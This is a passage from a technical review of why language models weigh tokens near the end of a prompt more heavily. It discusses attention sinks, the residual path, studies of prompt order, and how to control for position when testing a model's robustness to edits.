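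The 24 results are also not fully independent. If weakening attention moves influence towards the end, strengthening it a little will probably move influence towards the start, and influence that leaves one end has to go somewhere else. The results are closer to six tests, one for each model, and six correct results out of six would occur by chance about once in 64 tries. This is still decent evidence that the residual path helps to cause recency in trained models, because it comes from changing the balance between attention and the residual path and observing the effect.

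### What the theory leaves out

Chowdhury omits feed-forward networks from the rollout because they don't move information between positions, but they could still amplify a change at one position and suppress it at another. Huan and Yuan's equations include a separate term for such local effects, as well as its interactions with the attention and residual terms.

The rollout also treats attention as fixed, but replacing a token changes its key and therefore how strongly every later position attends to it. Chowdhury shows that this effect becomes negligible in very wide networks with random weights. After training it can be large, for example when replacing a name makes the last position stop attending to that position. An average over thousands of passages does not show such changes.

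Different kinds of word may have different profiles too. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position matters to next-word predictions at every layer. It found more recency for function words such as "the" and "of", and more primacy for content words. A theory based only on position can't explain this difference. But the profiles barely changed when the researchers scrambled the words, which favours a structural explanation.

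Rahimi and colleagues also report that recency grows steadily from layer to layer, while primacy is slight and fades. This is compatible with the claim that more layers mean more primacy if their measure counts influence from each layer onwards. In that case the rollout also predicts more recency in later layers, because a vector in a late layer has few layers left in which to reach the last position. In the four-token example with uniform attention and $\lambda = 0.2$, the last token has a weight of 0.723 counted from the input and 0.85 counted from the second layer.

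Training is the largest omission. Chowdhury trained a Qwen2 0.5B from scratch for 100 steps and measured the influence of each position after every step. Sharp peaks appeared at particular positions within about 50 steps, but the middle of the profile stayed low compared with the end. He takes this as a sign that training doesn't overcome the architecture. A run of 100 steps on 50 documents is weak evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens, although the fully trained version also had a U-shaped profile.

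His measure is also less suitable for trained networks. It tracks the sum of the scores of all vocabulary items before the softmax, which can change while the probabilities stay the same. The choice of measure hardly affects the shape of the curve in an untrained network, but this may not be true once the model has learned to use different tokens for different predictions.

Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on data in which they controlled the position of the relevant item. Each sequence contained eight labelled items followed by a query that matched one of them, and the network had to give the matching item's label. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured the first position more strongly, a distance penalty reduced this preference, and no U-shape appeared. When the match was always either the first or the last item, two-layer networks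 with a positional encoding did best at the two ends and worst in the middle. Networks with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favour the first position and never the last, even though the match was equally likely to be in either position.

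## Whether attention to recent tokens explains the effect

A common explanation of the recency effect is that the last position attends most to nearby tokens, so editing those tokens changes the output most. This is right only if attention favours recent tokens, a token's attention weight is a good guide to its influence, and changing the attention changes how much an edit shifts the output. The evidence that attention favours recent tokens is decent. But weight is often a poor guide to influence, and experiments that alter attention mostly measure accuracy rather than the effect of an edit.

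Attention to recent tokens also can't explain why the last token matters, because that token's vector reaches the prediction along the residual path without any attention. At most, it explains why the tokens just before the last one matter.

### Where attention goes

*Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports attention weights on Wikipedia text, averaged over heads, for Qwen2.5 7B and a long-context version of Llama 3 8B. Within a 16-token window, the current token and its nearest neighbours received clearly more attention than the other tokens. The window is too short to show how attention to these tokens compares with attention to the start of the text.

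Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured attention at every distance between tokens. They ranked each attention weight among all the weights from the same position, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and averaged the ranks by distance. In GPT-2 models that they trained on neuroscience papers, adjacent tokens and the most distant ones both ranked high, more so in some layers than in others. They found the same general pattern in the standard GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models.

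Ranks don't show how large the attention weights are. A token with 80% of the attention and a runner-up with 2% have almost the same rank. The high rank of distant tokens may also come largely from the first token. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the first token is in one of the ten pairs that are 1,014 tokens apart and in the only pair that is 1,023 tokens apart.

The pattern also depends on the training text. When Luo and colleagues trained models on text with the token order scrambled, the ranks generally fell with distance in most layers.

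Averaging over all positions can make a head look more local than it is at the end of a prompt. *BOSCH* (2026) scores a head's locality as

$$s = \sum_{d=0}^{W-1} p(d),$$

where $p(d)$ is the share of the head's total attention that goes to tokens $d$ places back, and $W$ is the size of a window of recent tokens. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see in a 1,000-token text, and $W$ is 100. At the last position, 10% of its attention falls in the window. Over all positions together the score is about 0.33, because early positions have few or no distant tokens to attend to.

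### Heads that attend to the previous token

Some attention heads attend only to the preceding token and others to the whole sequence, according to *AdaRoPE* (2026). *Round and Round We Go!* (2024) shows two extreme cases in Gemma 7B: a first-layer head in which each position attends to the token before it, and a last-layer head in which each position attends to itself. The paper proves that a head can learn either pattern with RoPE but neither without positional encoding.

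Heads that attend to the previous token rely on the pairs of numbers that RoPE rotates fastest. If a pair turns by one radian per token, the head can make its cosine peak one token back. The cosine is then 1 at that distance and about 0.54 at distances of zero and two, a large enough difference for the head to use. For a pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the difference is about 0.000000005, which is too small to distinguish adjacent tokens.

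A fast pair comes full circle after about six tokens. At a distance of seven, its cosine is back to 0.96, so the head needs pairs with several speeds to avoid attending there as well. As expected from this, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) found that attention from previous-token heads in RoPE models peaks at one token back, with a periodic ripple at other distances.

GPT-2 learns a vector for each position instead of using RoPE. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) calculated from GPT-2's weights how much position alone adds to its attention scores, and found that it also adds more for nearby tokens.

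Many heads attend more to recent tokens than to earlier ones. But a previous-token head at the last position attends only to the token just before it, and in a chat prompt that token usually belongs to the template, which testers rarely edit.

### Attention sinks

The token that receives the most attention is often the first one, however far away it is. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" for such tokens in 2023. They showed that a model limited to a sliding window of recent tokens performs well only if it can also attend to the sink. Other researchers had described similar behaviour in 2019 under names such as "null attention".

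Barbero and colleagues measured attention to the opening token in the Llama 3.1 models, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. The share of heads that gave this token an average of at least 80% of their attention was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In the 405B model, the opening token therefore received at least 63% of all attention (the paper reports almost 80% for a typical prompt). If attention weight measured influence, this token would be the main influence on every prediction.

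The first token can receive a lot of attention but add little to the attention output, because its value vector is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key normally gives a low score, but the score also depends on the angle between key and query. If a query has length 10, a first-token key with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 9, while an ordinary key with length 5 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 2.5. After the exponential, the first token has about 665 times the weight of the ordinary token.

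This arrangement lets a head add almost nothing to the output when it has nothing useful to contribute. The softmax forces its weights to add up to one, so it can't give every token zero weight, but it can put most of the weight on a token with a tiny value vector. Barbero and colleagues show a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends to the sink unless the previous token is an apostrophe, in which case it switches sharply to the apostrophe. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the sink has the shortest.

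A case with two tokens shows how the ranking can reverse:

| | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (sink) | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Previous token | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The sink has four times the weight of the previous token but contributes only a fifth as much to the update.

Even this product doesn't measure the effect of an edit. If the previous token is replaced by one with the same weight and a value vector of the same length, the update changes by at most 0.80, and only if the new vector points in the opposite direction. Deleting the sink gives the previous token all the attention and raises its contribution from 0.40 to 2.0, a change of about 1.6. Deleting a token that contributes almost nothing can therefore change the update substantially, because the attention it received goes to other tokens.

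Barbero and colleagues found a similar effect in small models they trained. When a special opening token was always present in training, removing it from the input made the sink disappear and raised the model's prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In a model trained without one, the sink formed at the first token of the text, whatever it was. The effect of an edit at position 1 could therefore depend on the model and the edit, since replacing the first word could leave the sink in place in a model trained without the opening token, while deleting that token could badly disrupt a model trained with it.

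### Measuring influence instead of weight

One remedy is to calculate each token's contribution from the vectors that attention moves. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe a method that does this, called ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues published in 2022. It accounts for the value vectors and the matrix that maps a head's output back to the residual path, both of which raw weights miss. In the two-token case, such a measure would rank the previous token first. However, it describes the contributions within one prompt as it stands and doesn't predict how the attention weights would change after an edit.

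Gradients do include that response, at least for tiny changes. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of the token at position $t$ as

$$\| v^\top J_t \|_2,$$

where $J_t$ is the matrix of slopes of the model's final vector with respect to that token's embedding, and $v$ is a direction in the space of final vectors. The choice of $v$ determines which kind of output change the score measures. One option is the direction that raises the score of a particular next token. Another is the direction in which a small step changes the whole output distribution most, as measured by KL divergence, which is closer to what this report calls output shift.

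They checked the scores in six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters by setting the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and recording how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. With Llama 3.2 3B on story passages, the combined result for the whole-distribution score was −1.17, compared with −0.23 for randomly chosen tokens. The score finds tokens that affect the prediction, but they didn't test attention weights this way, so the experiment can't show how much worse those would have done.

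Their examples with number sequences are harder to reconcile with a fixed preference for recent tokens. When Llama 3.2 1B continued a chaotic series with recurring patterns, the most influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. When it continued a random walk, which has no such patterns, influence was mostly in the later part of the prompt. The same model can thus show recency or not, depending on whether the earlier text helps with the prediction. (One random walk also had raised influence at the very start, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the attention sink, so sinks can complicate gradient measures too.)

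*Beyond Suffixes*, a study of edits found by search, provides similar evidence. Inputs placed at the start of a prompt changed the output even though later layers attended mostly to other tokens.

### The indirect route

An early token can affect the prediction even if the last position doesn't attend to it directly. Attention can copy the token's content to a later position, which the last position can then attend to. Previous-token heads copy over a distance of one position, adding each token's content to the next token's vector.

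Suppose a 200-token prompt has a name at position 5. In an early layer, 50% of position 190's attention goes to the name. In a later layer, 30% of the last position's attention goes to position 190 and none goes to the name. The route from the name to the last position then has a weight of $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Token 195 receives 10% of the last position's attention directly and has no other route, so its weight is 0.10. A plot of the last position's attention would show none on the name and a lot near the end, even though replacing the name might change the output more than replacing token 195.

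The closing tokens of a chat template come after the user's whole message, so their vectors can carry information from any part of it, which the last position can then pick up by attending to them. If a model works this way, heavy attention to the template doesn't show which user tokens matter. How much a particular model relies on this route has to be measured, for example by overwriting the vectors at the template positions.

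Short attention windows don't rule out the indirect route either. If each position can attend only to itself and the 15 tokens before it, information can still travel up to 480 tokens through 32 layers. Gemma 3 has five local attention layers for every global one.

Rahimi and colleagues measured how recency grows from layer to layer, and their results give some indirect support. They used windows of ten words, so an even spread would give the last two words 20% of the total. These two had about 30–40% in early layers, and their share rose in later layers until nearly everything was at the last word. It has to end there because the model predicts from the last vector alone. The steady rise before that would be expected if content moves into late positions along the way, though Rahimi and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. The share could also rise because the last position reads directly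 from early tokens in one layer after another.

### What happens when researchers change the attention

If attention to recent tokens causes recency, reducing it should make late edits matter less. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* comes closest to testing this. It removed the effect of position from each attention head, which lowered attention to near tokens and raised it for distant ones. Together with the smaller order effects described earlier, this is evidence that positional attention contributes to recency. However, those order effects came from moving whole worked examples, so the finding may not apply to editing one token.

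Hsieh and colleagues reported in 2024 that correcting attention for its positional bias helps models use long contexts. Their result also concerns how well a model finds information, so it doesn't show whether the correction would make edits at different positions have more similar effects.

Another approach is to remove attention heads. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the heads in each block by the average distance of the tokens they attend to, then removed either the quarter with the longest distances or the quarter with the shortest. It tested diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Their accuracy fell as the relevant evidence got further from the masked token, a kind of bias toward nearby text. Yet removing the long-distance heads hurt performance much more than removing the local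 ones, especially when the evidence was far away. Local heads may be less important than their attention patterns suggest, although the result may not carry over to decoder-only models.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) controlled which RoPE rotation speeds a model could use and found that this changed its pattern of accuracy. Heads with access to the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions could do well on tasks that depend on a token's identity rather than its position. Because the tasks were designed to separate identity from position, the result shows that positional attention can affect performance, but not how much it does in ordinary prompts.

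Unusually, Barbero and colleagues both edited a prompt, replacing "greatest" with "best", and changed the model's attention by removing the opening token. Without that token, the edit spread further and the attention maps were much smoother. This fits the idea that attention sinks limit the effect of edits. But removing the token may also have damaged the model, as it did in their small models, and they edited only one position.

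The rescaling experiment in the previous section may not contradict the common explanation that attention to recent tokens causes the effect. Weakening all attention moved influence towards the last 26 positions, which seems to be the opposite of what that explanation predicts. But those positions include the last token, and weaker attention strengthens its residual path relative to everything else. The influence of the other 25 positions could therefore have fallen even though the total for all 26 rose.

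A more direct test would edit tokens at several distances from the end, measure the total variation each time, and repeat this while blocking the last position's attention to its nearest neighbours. If direct attention is the cause, the difference between the effects of late and early edits should then shrink considerably. Some of the blocked attention would probably go to the sink, so the test would also need a comparison that blocks an equal amount of attention to distant tokens. If late edits still had a much larger effect, the next step would be to block attention to the edited token from every later position, which would also block the indirect routes.

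## Whether position matters or what usually stands there

Most prompts end with a question, an instruction about the answer format and the template's reply marker. A late edit therefore often changes a token that determines the answer, and researchers can easily mistake the effect of the token's role for an effect of its position.

Suppose a prompt consists of a 150-token passage about a museum, followed by the question "Which room is not open on Sunday?" Replacing "not" with "now" reverses the question. Replacing "quiet" with "small" in the passage's description of the garden doesn't change the correct answer. If the "not" edit gives a total variation of 0.60 and the "quiet" edit gives 0.02, the whole 30-fold difference could come from what the two words do, rather than from "not" being closer to the end of the prompt.

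A tester could learn more by also putting the question before the passage and repeating both edits. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Edited word | Near the start | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
| "not" in the question | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Adjective in the passage | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Moving a word from the start to the end adds 0.10 for "not" and 0.02 for the adjective, an average of 0.06. Editing "not" instead of the adjective adds 0.48 near the start and 0.56 near the end, an average of 0.52. The averages add up to the original difference of 0.58, so position accounts for about a tenth of it.

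Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of distance, because reordering a prompt also changes which tokens can attend to which. Under the causal mask, the passage's tokens can attend to the question only if the question comes first.

### Moving a block of examples

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same five worked examples between four places: the start and end of the system prompt (the general instructions that open a chat) and the start and end of the user's message. The examples come before the question except when they are at the end of the user's message.

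They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, all compressed to 4-bit weights. The eight tasks covered news topics, logical inference, science questions, general knowledge, reading comprehension, arithmetic and two kinds of news summary. The largest effect in question answering was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy, examples just before the question | Accuracy, examples after the question | Flip rate, examples after the question |
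|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 50% | 38% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 57% | 23% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 29% | 43.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 69% | 41% | 40% |
| Cohere 8B | 93% | 5% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 57% | 22.5% |
| Cohere 32B | 96% | 86% | 12% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56% | 12% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 77% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 81% | 82% | 3.5% |

The average flip rate is 31%. Nearly 26% of answers went from right to wrong, and under 6% went from wrong to right. The two largest models' answers changed least, but size doesn't explain all the variation, since the two 8B models differ greatly.

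The flip rates have some problems. Cobbina and Zhou say they compare each arrangement with the one that has the examples at the start of the user's message, but their table gives that arrangement itself an average flip rate of 12%, when it should be zero. If the baseline was, for instance, a separate run with different examples, about 12% of answers may change even when the examples stay in place. Mixtral's figures can't share a baseline, because a 44-point fall in accuracy requires at least 44% of answers to change. The flip rates also leave out answers that changed from one wrong option to another.

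The figure of over 30% doesn't apply to question answering in general either. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the average flip rate was about 8% whether the examples came after the question or at the start of the system prompt.

Cohere 8B's accuracy of 5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model was probably doing something other than answering the question, such as responding to the last example or writing answers that the scoring program couldn't match to an option.

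The three arrangements with the question last are more informative about distance. Average MMLU accuracy was 68.9% with the examples at the start of the system prompt, 69.5% at its end and 68.7% at the start of the user's message. Bringing the examples closer to the end made no significant difference until they displaced the question, and then accuracy fell to 45.2%. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the order of question and examples matters. (The arrangement with the question first also adds the words "Answer this question", so the content isn't quite identical.)

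Some large models did better when the question came before the examples. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3 70B's score rose from 12 to 42 with this order, while Llama 3 3B's fell from 37 to 12.

### The pull of the last example

Worked examples all have the same role, so comparing the first with the last removes much of the confound. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, then asked it to label new reviews, half of which were negative. It labelled nearly 90% of them negative, although most of the examples were positive.

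Zhao and colleagues also gave the model four answered factual questions and a new question, and counted how often it repeated one of the four answers. It repeated the first and second answers 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points more often than was correct. The excess was 14.3 points for the third answer and 16.1 for the fourth, nearly twice that for the first. This suggests that changing the last answer would shift the output more than changing the first, though they reordered examples and didn't edit individual answers.

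Newer models don't always behave this way. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". They found about two dozen attention heads in Qwen3 that lower the score of whichever label came last. Removing these heads left the model biased towards the most recent label. The bias that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore still exist inside such models, but be cancelled out by other components. Gao and Gao tested base models (models without instruction tuning) on two-label tasks with up to twelve examples, so the balance may differ in chat models.

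*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a recency effect. It studies prompts whose examples all have the same label, which can lead a model to repeat that label whatever the new item means. To counter this, it suggests adding one correctly labelled example of another kind at the end. Without the chat template, the gap between prompts that cause this fixation and control prompts was 52 to 87 percentage points in two instruction-tuned models. With the template, the gap was 18 points in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and the pattern reversed in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A recency effect measured on raw text may therefore not hold for the same model in a chat.

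### Putting the question first

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) found that models relied on a passage less when it came last in the prompt, which suggests that being close to the end is not what gives text its influence. They tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice reading questions. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% when the passage came before the question and answer options to 54.5% when it came after them, almost the same as with no passage at all.

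When the passage moved to the end of the prompt, its share of influence on the answer, estimated from gradients, fell from 0.80 to 0.34. Replacing a word in the passage would probably change the answer less there, even though the word would be closer to the prediction. Ok and Lee didn't edit any words to test this.

Their explanation is the causal mask. When the options come before the passage, their vectors can't contain any information from it, so the model has to compare the options with the passage at the very last position. Several interventions support this:

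- Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.
- Overwriting the options' vectors with those from the passage-first prompt, in the middle and later layers, raised it by 6 points.
- Letting the models write out their reasoning cut the gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points.

Blocking the options' attention to the passage in the passage-first order reduced accuracy to 42.5%. This is well below the 54.5% that the experiment was meant to reproduce, so the block probably did other damage.

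The causal mask doesn't explain all of the results. The gap was 22 points when the correct answer was the first option and 10 points when it was the last. None of the options can attend to a passage that comes after them, so the mask alone wouldn't cause this difference.

Older models show a similar advantage when the text comes before the question. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) reports average accuracy of 49.9% with the text first and 36.4% with the question first. Putting the text first raised GPT-J's accuracy from 33.3% to 64.5% on one dataset but lowered it by a point on another. The advantage can depend on length. In *LongReason* (2025), GPT-4o did about equally well with either order in shorter prompts but much worse with the question first in longer ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did poorly with the question first. *Giraffe* (2023) found a clear advantage for putting the question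 last only at 24,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Models that also read images give mixed results. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), Qwen3-VL 8B scored 8.1 points lower on one benchmark and 9.5 lower on another when the question came before the image. But in *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), which also tests visual judgments, moving the question from first to last in prompts without hints raised accuracy by only 0.5 points in Qwen3 and lowered it by 2.1 points in GPT-4.1 mini.

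These experiments all measure accuracy, and they show that the order of a prompt's parts can matter more than how far any one part is from the end. They don't show how much a model's output would change if the question were edited in either position. Editing a question at the start might change the output just as much as editing one at the end, because the question still determines what the model has to do.

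Having the question at the end also doesn't fully explain the U-shape in retrieval tests. The 2023 *Lost in the Middle* study placed the question both before and after the documents, and accuracy still depended on where the relevant document was.

### Scrambling the words

Rahimi and colleagues found that influence profiles barely change when the words are scrambled, which looks like direct evidence that position matters apart from meaning. Their design separates position from word choice. They slid a ten-word window along each text, one word at a time, so each word appeared once at every position in the window. They dropped words too near the edges of the text to appear at every position. The late peak in influence therefore can't come from certain words tending to appear at the end.

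For each window, they increased the input gradually from zeros to the real embeddings and added up how much each position contributed to the next-token score along the way. They did this for GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B on eight texts, plus one 957-word story with its words in random order. In each layer, the profiles for different texts, including the scrambled one, correlated above 0.99.

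A single high peak can dominate a correlation. Suppose one profile gives the last word 55% of the influence and each of the other nine words 5%. A second profile also gives the last word 55%, but its first eight words alternate between 7% and 3%, and the ninth gets 5%. The correlation between the two profiles is 0.993, although some words in the second have more than twice the influence of their neighbours. The scrambling result is therefore good evidence that the late peak survives scrambling, but weaker evidence about the rest of the curve.

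Rahimi and colleagues also scaled the scores to sum to one, so the profile would have looked the same even if scrambling had halved every word's influence. The profile is also an average, so a single decisive word might not show up in it.

The rotation doesn't completely separate position from role either. The last word in the window comes directly before the prediction, and in ordinary text that word limits what can follow grammatically. Scrambling removes the grammar, but the model learned from ordinary text and may still use the last word to predict the next one. A position effect would therefore appear in this test whether it came from training or from the architecture.

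Each input was only a ten-word window, with no question or task. A check with 50-word inputs on two stories gave similar results. Neither test shows whether the pattern holds for a single word in a prompt of several hundred tokens.

### Recency as a learned habit

The same architecture can learn to favour different positions. Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Some models had to recall the whole list in any order, and tended to start from the beginning. Others had to recall only the last one to seven items, and did better on items closer to the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed U-shaped recall of the whole list, remembering items near either end better than those in the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything when trained on both, but it started from both ends.

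These results show that training can create a recency effect, although the task almost guarantees one here. Remembering the first item never helps a model that only has to recall the last seven. In ordinary text, nearby words often help to predict the next one, so training on it probably creates a milder recency effect.

Instruction tuning could strengthen this tendency, since a chat model is trained on many conversations that end with a request. The best evidence against this is Ok and Lee's comparison of nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The gap between the two prompt orders was nearly the same in both groups. Giving the models up to five examples in the less familiar order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

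Ok and Lee conclude that unfamiliarity isn't the main cause, and instruction tuning seems to have had little effect on the gap. But base models also learn from text in which questions usually follow the passages they refer to, so the comparison can't rule out a habit from the original training. Ok and Lee's comparison of architectures is more persuasive. The gap was 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, and almost zero in BERT and similar models. But these models also differ from the others in their training, and a gap between prompt orders isn't the same as greater sensitivity to late edits.

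If some recency is learned, further training should be able to reduce it. *Position-Aware Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning Approach for Reducing Positional Bias in LLMs* (2024) substantially reduced positional bias in recommendation and link-prediction tasks by combining training on shuffled candidate orders with a small added module that gives the model each document's position. Because the two changes were combined, the results don't show how much shuffled training alone would reduce the bias. Cobbina and Zhou also propose training on examples in random positions, but leave this to future work.

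### How much of the late effect remains

At least part of the late effect doesn't depend on a closing question. Herasimchyk and colleagues used passages with no closing question or template, and the influence profiles still peaked late. Rahimi and colleagues found a late peak with the same words at every position. For next-word prediction in plain text, most of the peak therefore probably remains when the choice of words is held fixed, although it could still be partly learned.

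In prompts that set a task, role probably explains much more of the difference than position does. Gao and Gao changed a sentence's role without moving it. They replaced the sentence in one worked example and measured the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong labels. In a prompt with six examples, a replacement from the other class, such as a complaint in place of a compliment, lowered this gap by 2.87 nats. A replacement of the same class and length changed it by only 0.08. The effect of the other-class replacement was much smaller in Llama, at 0.23 nats. These edits replaced whole sentences rather than single tokens, but the sentence was in the same place each time.

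No study allows an estimate of what share of the late effect remains for a one-token edit. Such an estimate would require editing the same word, in the same role, at several distances from the end and measuring the output shift each time. *Mixing Matters* (2026) comes close because it moves only the document with the answer and keeps the question, the other documents and the prompt length fixed, but it measures retrieval accuracy rather than output shift.

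## How to control for position in a robustness test

Nobody yet knows how much of the effect of late edits comes from position alone, so a tester comparing two models has to control for position when designing the test. Most of this work happens before the first run, when the tester chooses the edits and their positions.

### Fixing the end of the prompt

In a chat prompt, testers should measure distance from the last token of the template rather than the last token the user wrote. Templates differ in length, so the user's last token might be at distance 5 in one model and 25 in another. A tester who compares the two models should state how many template tokens follow the user's text in each, so that readers can also work out distances from the end of that text.

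Edits to the final token need their own line in the results, because the continuity theorem does not cover them. In a chat prompt that token is part of the template, but in raw text a random edit will sometimes change it.

Inserting tokens at the very end of a prompt can also change which task the model performs. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) inserted the same meaningless tokens at four places in mathematics prompts. On one set of problems, accuracy was 75.0% with the tokens between the system prompt and the question, 69.6% with them at the start of the system prompt and 51.2% with them at a random place. With the tokens at the very end, accuracy was zero because the model repeated them instead of solving the problem. A tester who averaged that zero into the results for the last part of the prompt would mistake this change of task for a very large recency effect.

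### Moving one edit through one prompt

One way to test several positions in the same prompt is to edit the words already at chosen distances from the end, such as 10, 40 and 160 tokens. This keeps the prompt in its natural order, but the edited words differ between positions.

A tester can control for position by putting the edit in a sentence that makes sense anywhere in the prompt, then moving that sentence. Suppose a prompt lists 20 unrelated facts about a town and then asks a question. One fact is "The library closes at six", and the edit replaces "six" with "seven". The tester makes this sentence the 3rd, 10th or 18th fact and compares the outputs for "six" and "seven" at each position. Comparing every version with one original arrangement would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of moving the sentence. The test is also worth running twice, once with a question about the library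 and once with a question about something else, because a word that determines the answer can shift the output far more than an irrelevant word in the same position.

A robustness test should make the same number of edits at each position. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) used prompts with 32 labelled examples and altered the same number of them at the start, in the middle, at the end, at random places or in a custom arrangement. Placement mattered more for smaller models than for larger ones. In one setting with a Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 5.1 points higher with the altered examples in the middle than with random placement, and in others the difference was 0.1 points. But many of the accuracies were above 98%, so the larger models may look stable partly because they had little room to improve or get worse.

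Some edits can't be placed at every position in a prompt. An edit that contradicts an earlier statement, for example, has to come after that statement. Results for such edits are still useful, but they don't belong on a curve of sensitivity against position. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) placed disturbances at early, middle and late points of long conversations with eight models, and compared positions using only the kinds of disturbance whose position could vary.

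### Matching the edits

If a test edits different words at different positions, the tester has to make the edits comparable, because some kinds of edit change the output much more than others. In GPT-2, at an edit rate of 5%, Chan and colleagues found that synonyms changed the generated text by 0.13 on their scale from 0 to 1, random tokens by 0.18 and typing errors by 0.51. If most of the typing errors in a test fell late in the prompt and most of the synonyms early, the model would seem more sensitive to later edits even if position had no effect.

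(Part of that gap comes from the way of counting. The 5% refers to characters for typing errors and to tokens for random replacements, and a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one wrong letter if each letter has a 5% chance. Counting edited tokens avoids this.)

Three properties are worth matching:

- Part of speech, because function words and content words have different influence profiles, as Rahimi and colleagues found.
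- Token frequency, for both the old token and the new one, because a rare replacement may disturb the model wherever it stands.
- Change of meaning, which people can rate without seeing the position. At a minimum they should mark whether the edit changes the correct answer.

Rotating the edits through the places controls for properties that the experimenter did not think to match. With five movable sentences and five places, the first prompt has edit A at place 1, edit B at place 2 and so on. The second has edit B at place 1, edit C at place 2 and so on. After five prompts, every edit has been at every place once, so no place can look sensitive just because it got the strongest edit. Statisticians call this arrangement a Latin square.

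### Replacements, insertions and deletions

The simplest way to keep the prompt length fixed is to replace one token with one other token. This needs checking after tokenisation, because two words with the same number of letters can have different numbers of tokens. An insertion or deletion shifts every later token, so its effect needs a separate curve plotted against position.

Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from measuring a word's influence to suppressing the word. Deleting it would have shifted all the later positions, so they left it in place and set its keys and values to zero in every layer. To check whether the choice of method mattered, they used each one to pick the word to suppress. Deletion and zeroing picked the same word on 90.3% of mathematics questions with Qwen 3.5 4B and on 92.0% with Gemma 3 12B. The change in position therefore seems to have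 little effect on which word is ranked most influential, although it may still affect how much the output changes. Zeroing also leaves some of the word's influence in place, because a key of zero gives a score of zero, which still takes a share of the attention, and later prompt tokens already contain some of the word's content.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers another way to separate the effect of damaged words from the effect of added length. It compares typing errors with fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the prompt but leave the original words intact. If fillers at a given place shift the output as much as typing errors do there, damage to the words can't fully explain the effect of the errors.

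Whether an edit alters or adds tokens may also matter when comparing architectures. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang et al., 2026) compared altering tokens in a multiple-choice template ("Answer" to "ANSWER") with adding them (one colon to two). Nine of ten dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were more sensitive to additions. Five of six mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, were more sensitive to alterations.

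Their measure isn't an output shift. They mask combinations of words in the question and options to find out how much each combination adds to the score of the correct answer. They do this under two versions of the template and compare the contributions $I$ and $I'$ by

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2},$$

averaged over the combinations that matter most. This is 0 if the contribution stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. In an example from the paper, one contribution went from 0.624 to 0.608, which gives 0.03, and another went from 0.518 to −0.059, which gives 2. A model can have many unstable contributions and still give the same answer. Qin and colleagues found that most of the important contributions were unstable even when the output stayed the same, though models with higher scores did tend to give less consistent answers.

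The differences between altering and adding were also small. On average, the dense models scored 0.027 higher for additions, and the mixture-of-experts models scored 0.021 higher for alterations. Scores across the 50 models in the study ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. If the two kinds of change were equally disruptive, a split at least as lopsided as the dense models' nine to one would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as the mixture-of-experts models' five to one about 22% of the time. So the pattern for dense models is probably real, at least for these templates, but the pattern for mixture-of-experts models could easily be due to chance.

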